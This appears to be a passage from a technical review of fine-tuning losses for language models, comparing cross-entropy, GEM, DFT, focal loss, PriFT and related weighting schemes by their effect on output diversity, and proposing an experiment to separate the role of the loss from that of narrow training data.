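Li and colleagues found that GEM improved success over many attempts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the UltraFeedback data for three epochs with each loss. Output entropy was 0.42 after ordinary SFT and 0.76 after GEM. Weight decay and noise in the input embeddings, two common remedies for overfitting, left entropy close to that of ordinary SFT, at 0.41 and 0.43.

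Models trained with ordinary SFT and with GEM solved nearly the same share of HumanEval problems in a single attempt, 32.7% and 32.6%. With 100 attempts per problem, they solved 75.5% and 82.5%. In chat, a reward model picked the best of 32 answers to each question, and a judge compared it with GPT-4's answer. GEM's win rate was 3.1 points higher than ordinary SFT's. Average scores on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 points with ordinary SFT.

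Klypa and Cherednichenko's results are more mixed. On the same Alpaca data, GEM cut the overlap among Llama-3.1-8B's answers to short writing prompts from 44.5 to 25.9, with almost no drop in quality. Since only the loss differed, this is good evidence that the choice of loss affects how varied the wording is. But when they trained three mathematics models, all three GEM versions solved fewer GSM8K problems over repeated attempts than the ordinary SFT versions, by 3.6 to 6.0 points, although their average success per attempt was higher. On another test, MinervaMath, all three GEM versions solved more problems. So a loss that makes wording more varied may not produce more varied ways of solving a problem.

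### Multiplying the loss by the probability

Another criticism of cross-entropy concerns the targets that the model finds unlikely. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the target token. The gradient of the log-probability is thus the gradient of the probability divided by $p$. This division magnifies the gradient 100 times for a target at 0.01 but only 1.1 times for one at 0.9, so unlikely targets dominate training.

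Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability $p$. It treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient, so the factor cancels the $1/p$ in the gradient of $\log p$ and leaves $\nabla_\theta\, p$. The push on the target's logit changes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, which reduces it from 0.99 to 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$ but only from 0.10 to 0.09 at $p = 0.9$.

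This protects the model from large changes in response to odd or mistaken tokens. For variety, however, it is worse than cross-entropy. If token $i$ follows a context with probability $q_i$ in the data, the average change in its logit is proportional to

$$p_i \left( q_i - \sum_j q_j\, p_j \right)$$

DFT removes variety even when the data contain it. It raises a token's logit if the token's frequency in the data exceeds the average frequency of the tokens the model would pick. If one token follows a context three times as often as another, DFT keeps raising the more frequent token's logit until that token has all the probability.

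*Focal loss*, a method from image recognition, does roughly the opposite. It multiplies the loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, which reduces the influence of tokens that the model already predicts well. In Klypa and Cherednichenko's tests, it lowered the overlap for Llama from 44.5 to 28.3. Their method, TOFU, which combines focal loss with GEM, lowered the overlap to 20.9.

The table compares the four losses when the model is a lookup table with two possible tokens. The middle columns give the push on the target's logit, and the last column gives the probabilities training settles at if the data contain the two tokens in a 3 to 1 ratio.

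| Loss | Push at $p = 0.01$ | Push at $p = 0.9$ | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| GEM, $\beta = 0.7$ | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.68 and 0.32 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 1.06 | 0.003 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| DFT | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 1 and 0 |

A loss can therefore reduce variety by itself, but cross-entropy does not when the data are varied and plentiful. It is the only one of the four losses that reproduces the proportions in the data. GEM and focal loss make the model's output more varied than the data, which helps if the data are less varied than they should be. With a single target per context, all four losses push the model towards the same one-hot distribution and differ only in how quickly they change each token's probability.

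### The target that each method implies

Xie and colleagues compare such methods by asking which target distribution would produce the same training step under cross-entropy. If $g$ is the gradient of a loss with respect to the logits, the implied target is $Q = p - g$, with $p$ now standing for the whole distribution. For a loss that multiplies each token's cross-entropy by a weight $w$,

$$Q = w\, e_y + (1-w)\, p$$

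The weight sets how much probability the target gives to the token in the data. The rest of the target's probability follows the model's current predictions, so it adds nothing to the gradient. Lowering a token's weight makes the model learn less from that token but doesn't teach it which alternatives are better.

The formula for $Q$ doesn't always give a valid probability distribution. Under GEM, if the model assigns 0.9 to a wrong token and 0.1 to the target, the implied probability of the wrong token is about −0.06. In that case $Q$ still describes the direction of the step, but no model could match it.

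Xie and colleagues' own method, Target-SFT, keeps DFT's weight but distributes the remaining probability according to a blend of the model's predictions and those of a second model, the teacher. They report that it did better than the alternatives in ten combinations of reasoning dataset and model. But the other methods don't have the teacher's information, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from the design of the target.

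Another problem with DFT is that its weight changes as the model trains. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, found that the probabilities of tokens the model initially favoured rose to nearly 1, while those of the least likely tokens fell towards zero. Each gain in probability increases the token's weight, which makes the next gain larger. *PriFT* instead takes the weight from a frozen copy of the pretrained model.

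They compared the two weightings by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Average accuracy on three medical tests was 31.4% before training and 33.4% after ordinary SFT. It was 29.6% after SFT weighted by the probabilities of the model being trained, and 35.8% after SFT weighted by the pretrained model's probabilities. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@16 was 14.76 points higher when weighting by the pretrained model's probabilities than by those of the model being trained.

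One would expect this gain in pass@16 from the difference in weights. With fixed weights, training settles at probabilities proportional to each token's frequency in the data times its weight. If the pretrained model finds two tokens equally likely and the data contain them in a ratio of 3 to 1, PriFT settles at 0.75 and 0.25, whereas DFT would end at 1 and 0.

Both methods assume that a token is a poor one to learn from if the model assigns it a low probability. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) object in *What Should SFT Learn?* that such a token may be exactly what the demonstration should teach. It could be a quirk of one writer's style, or it could be the step in a proof that the model would have missed.

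To tell these apart, they measure how much the question helps a frozen copy of the model to predict the token. Let $p_0$ be the token's probability given the question and the answer so far, and $p_0^-$ its probability given only the answer so far. Their score is

$$c = \frac{\log p_0 - \log p_0^-}{-\log p_0^-}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. It is the share of the surprise that the question removes. The weight on the token's loss is then

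$$w = \frac{p\,(e^{c/\lambda} - 1)}{1 + p\,(e^{c/\lambda} - 1)}$$

where $p$ is the token's current probability and a smaller $\lambda$ allows larger steps.

Suppose two target tokens both have a probability of 0.02 at the start of training. Without the question, the first would have a probability of 0.0001, so its $c$ is 0.58. The second would still have a probability of 0.02, so its $c$ is 0. The table shows the probability each method's implied target gives these tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0.2 for illustration.

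| Method | Question helps | Question doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| PriFT, weighted by probability | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Conditional information gain | 0.27 | 0.02 |

DFT and PriFT start with the same implied target, but once training has raised the token's probability to 0.5, DFT's target is 0.75 and PriFT's is 0.51.

Gu and colleagues report better results on mathematics and code than ordinary SFT and other weighting methods, but their method only partly answers their own objection. The weight still contains the factor $p$, so a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ and a score of 0.5 would get a weight of about 0.0001 in this example. A much smaller $\lambda$ would raise that weight, but the score would still be a problem for new facts. The pretrained model may infer from a question about an invented person what kind of answer to expect, but the question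 can't help it much in predicting the particular name. The score therefore favours tokens that the model can already partly predict.

### Separating the loss from the data

To separate the two causes, researchers could train with two losses on two versions of the same data. They would collect eight different good answers to each of several thousand prompts. For each prompt, one dataset would contain all eight answers once, and the other would contain one of them, chosen at random and repeated eight times. Each prompt would get the same number of updates in both cases, and the answers would come from the same sources.

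They would then train models on each dataset with cross-entropy and with GEM, and sample answers to new prompts of the same kind. They would also collect eight answers to each of those prompts from the original sources as a benchmark for variety. They would compare entropy, variety of meaning and pass@k at similar single-attempt accuracy. They would also test the cross-entropy models at a temperature of 1.43 to check whether GEM does more than flatten the distribution.

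If cross-entropy came close to the benchmark on eight different answers but fell well short on eight repetitions of one answer, the narrow data would explain the reduced variety. If cross-entropy fell short on both datasets and GEM did not, even against the higher temperature, the training loss would explain it. If GEM gave a large gain only on the repeated answers, that would suggest that a different loss can compensate for narrow data but isn't needed when the data are varied.
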